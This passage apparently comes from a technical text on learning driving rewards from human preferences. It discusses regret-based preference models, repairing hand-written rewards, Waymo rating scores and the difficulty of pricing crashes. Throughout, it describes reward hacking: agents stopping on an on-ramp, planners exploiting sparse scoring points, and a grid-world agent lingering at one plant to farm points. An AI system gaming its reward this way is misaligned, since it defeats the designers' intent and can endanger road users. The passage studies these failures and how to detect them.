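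Large neural networks have too many weights for this calculation, so a common substitute is to train several reward networks and ask about the pairs on which their predictions differ most. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used this as a baseline. They suspect that choosing uncertain pairs helps less in tasks where most situations are bad, because comparing two bad outcomes reveals little about good ones. This could well apply to driving, where an untrained policy crashes in many different ways.

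### Regret and summed reward

The Bradley–Terry model above assumes that people add up the reward in each clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2022 study led by Knox, *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, which found that another quantity, regret, predicts people's choices between short clips better. Regret measures how much the driver's actions reduced the best return still available:

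regret = Σ γᵗ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V* is the best achievable return from a situation, and Q* is the best achievable return after taking a particular action there.

Suppose a street is 300 metres long, each metre earns 1 point and a crash loses 100. In clip A, the car drives 50 metres and ends up 3 metres from a stationary lorry, too fast to stop. In clip B, it drives 30 metres and slows down safely. Without discounting:

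| | Reward in the clip | Best return after the clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 50 | 3 − 100 = −97 | 300 − (50 − 97) = 347 |
| Clip B | 30 | 270 | 300 − (30 + 270) = 0 |

Most people would choose B, although A has the higher summed reward. An algorithm that assumes people choose by summed reward may therefore infer that progress is bad, or that being near a lorry is bad in itself, which would make a driving habit part of the task.

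Comparing whole drives reduces this problem because people then see any crash. It also makes learning harder, because each answer covers hundreds of actions. Some researchers also dispute the definition of regret, and argue that a clip should be compared with the policy that produced it instead of with perfect driving.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons to correct an existing reward. They reason that a hand-written reward is often mostly right and needs changing in only a few situations. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a correction g, calculated by a neural network:

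repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record drives by this policy and by a reference policy, which may be mediocre.
3. Ask people to compare drives from the two policies.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far.

If people prefer the reference drive, the algorithm could match their answer by raising that drive's reward or lowering the other's. It favours lowering the rejected drive's reward, because reward hacking usually comes from rewarding something too highly. It also discourages changes to the rewards of pairs that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly. Both restrictions weaken as the number of these correctly ranked pairs grows.

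One of the four tests was the blocked on-ramp from Pan and colleagues, where a reward for average speed led automated cars to stop on the ramp. The reference policy imitated a few drives by the Intelligent Driver Model. Each round compared every one of 19 drives from one policy with every one of 19 from the other, for 361 comparisons. If a person needed 30 seconds for each comparison, a round would take about three hours.

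However, the researchers generated the answers from the simulator's true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking people. Real annotators would also have to notice the few drivers stuck on the ramp while most traffic was flowing well.

After two rounds, or 722 comparisons, repair performed about as well in the traffic test as learning a reward from scratch. In the other tests, which involved pandemic policy, insulin doses and a grid world, repair was clearly better at that stage. The traffic result therefore supports the claim that repair works, but not that it needs fewer comparisons than learning from scratch. The repaired traffic reward remained sound when the team trained new policies on it, including when they trained for longer than before.

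They also proved that, under idealised conditions, once the policy stops changing it is at least as good as the reference policy, though it may still fall short of the best policy. If the new policy already beats the reference and the reward ranks it higher too, the comparisons lead to no further changes, even if a much better way of driving exists. Comparison with a cautious but slow reference car could therefore expose a reward that favours crashes without revealing that the car trained on the repaired reward is still too aggressive.

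### Training a planner on human ratings

Ratings contain more information than choices because they also show how good people consider each option. Waymo had people rate up to three possible paths per scene for part of its dataset of difficult scenes. The resulting rater feedback score compares a planned path with each rated path at 3 and 5 seconds. A plan that stays close to a rated path gets that path's rating, and the score falls as the plan moves away from it. The final score is the highest score from these comparisons.

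Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, used this score to train a planner at the carmaker Li Auto. They identified two ways in which a planner could exploit it:

- A plan could swerve or jump between the scored points, as long as it was in the right place after 3 and 5 seconds.
- Because only the best match counts, a planner could overfit to whichever highly rated path was easiest to reproduce in the training scenes.

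They did not report seeing either behaviour in a trained planner, but changed the training reward in advance. The new version scores the plan after each of the first five seconds. It also replaces the maximum with a weighted average over the rated paths:

score = Σ wₚ yₚ dₚ, with wₚ proportional to exp(τyₚ)

Here yₚ is the rating of path p, and dₚ falls as the plan moves away from that path. A larger τ gives the higher-rated paths more weight. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving closer to one path.

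An average may open a different loophole, though. Suppose two paths rated 9 and 8 pass an obstacle on opposite sides. With τ at 0.3, a plan that matches the better path exactly and is far from the other scores 0.57 × 9 = 5.2. A plan halfway between the paths leads into the obstacle, but it scores 6.0 if d is still 0.7 for both paths. The original maximum would give 9 and 6.3, which ranks the plans correctly. Whether this can happen in practice depends on how quickly d falls with distance.

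The team trained the planner on 338 driving sequences and tested it on another 100 using Waymo's original score. For every scene, the planner generated two plans for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning left or slowing down, so that the plans differed enough to be told apart by their ratings. The best test score rose from 7.70 before reinforcement learning to 8.21 after it. Recorded human drives averaged 8.13 across the rated scenes, which aren't limited to the 100 test sequences, so the scores don't show that the planner beat the human drivers.

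The team also tested the changes to the reward separately:

| Training reward | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Original score | 7.99 |
| Extra scored points only | 7.97 |
| Weighted average only, τ = 1 | 8.15 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.13 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.21 |
| Extra points with a plain average | 7.83 |

The weighted average helped, while the extra points made almost no difference. But the test score still leaves out the path between 3 and 5 seconds, so it doesn't measure whether the extra points prevented swerving there. The differences in score are also small, and all the scores are somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best saved version of each planner using the same 100 sequences.

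In a version that generated plans for only one predicted manoeuvre per scene, the training score kept rising while the test score fell. Lu, Huang and colleagues call this the standard sign of reward hacking. It could equally be overfitting to 338 sequences. More rated scenes might fix overfitting, but they would not remove a true loophole in the reward. Like the NAVSIM score, the rating applies to a plan and not to the resulting drive.

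### Why comparisons cannot price a crash either

Annotators can watch simulated crashes, so comparisons avoid the shortage of crashes in recorded driving. But their answers will be nearly unanimous, and unanimous answers give only a lower bound on the crash penalty. Suppose 361 people each compare a crash with an otherwise identical drive, and all of them reject the crash. A penalty of 4.8 points would produce that result 5 per cent of the time, and any larger penalty would produce it more often. In the cyclist example, 4.8 points is equivalent to 19 seconds of delay. The best-fitting penalty is infinite, and penalties of 20 and 72 million fit the 361 answers almost equally well.

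Researchers could usefully ask people whether they would accept a small increase in risk to save a little time, as studies of the value of a statistical life do. Videos are a poor way to ask this, because few people could tell from them whether a policy crashes once in a thousand drives or once in a million.

Adding dangerous examples to the training data helps a planner recognise danger, but doesn't settle how much risk it should accept. Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeAlign-VLA* that most open driving datasets contain too few failures. Their program labels a drive as unsafe if its time-to-collision falls below a threshold, then generates a safer alternative. Training on both raised the NAVSIM score by 1.3 per cent, to 89.1. The threshold and the score used to choose the alternatives are still hand-written, so the method adds no human judgements about acceptable risk.

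For now, the practical approach is to set the collision penalty separately and learn the other terms from people. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an agent that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It adds a reward learned from 350 human comparisons to a hand-written reward that already includes large collision penalties. Designers then have to check the combined reward, because a large enough learned bonus could outweigh the penalty.

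### Driving style and unfamiliar drives

People also choose driving styles for reasons unrelated to safety. A passenger may prefer fast driving because they are late, or gentle driving because they get carsick. If a passenger chooses a drive that closely follows the car ahead, they may have accepted the risk, failed to notice it or liked the speed. A reward learned from the choice alone can't distinguish these explanations. Asking for reasons should help, and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* trains its network to predict people's stated reasons along with their choices.

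Personal rewards make this more serious. If the method of Huang, Wu and Lv is applied to a habitual tailgater, the learned reward will tend to include only a small penalty for short gaps. That accurately describes the driver, but a car that used the reward would impose the same risk on the person in front.

A learned reward may also score drives inaccurately when they are unlike those in its training data, and optimisation tends to find such drives. In the grid world of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, an agent had to water every tomato plant. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward learned from scratch correctly gave higher scores for visiting more plants. But it also gave points for every moment spent at a plant, so the agent stayed at one plant indefinitely to collect them. This is the same loophole as circling a roundabout to collect distance points, except that it was learned from comparisons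 rather than written into the formula.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes reduces the risk, though later training can still expose new errors in the reward. The repaired reward for insulin doses worked at first, but results worsened when the team trained a policy on it for much longer than during the repair.

### Checking a learned reward

Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without knowing the true one. The repair experiments could measure success only because the simulator had a true reward. On real roads, a team can test whether a reward predicts new human choices, but people may consistently overlook the same danger, and a reward that predicts their choices may overlook it too.

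Knox and colleagues suggest applying their eight checks to learned rewards as a partial test. The checks on preference order and risk tolerance require only the returns of a few staged drives, so they work even if the reward is an uninterpretable neural network. If a drive that crashes halfway gets a higher return than staying parked, the reward is unsafe, however well it predicts people's choices.

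Designers can look for loopholes in trained policies in the same way as before. Checking for missing or redundant terms is easy when the reward is a weighted list of features, as in the highway and city examples above, because people still chose the features. If the reward is a neural network, designers have to change one outcome at a time, such as the speed of an impact or the delay to a bus, and see whether the return changes.

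The warning about trial and error also applies here, because designers can tune the questions, the choice of drives or a setting such as τ until one algorithm scores well. A complete specification should include who the annotators were, what they saw and the exact question they answered.
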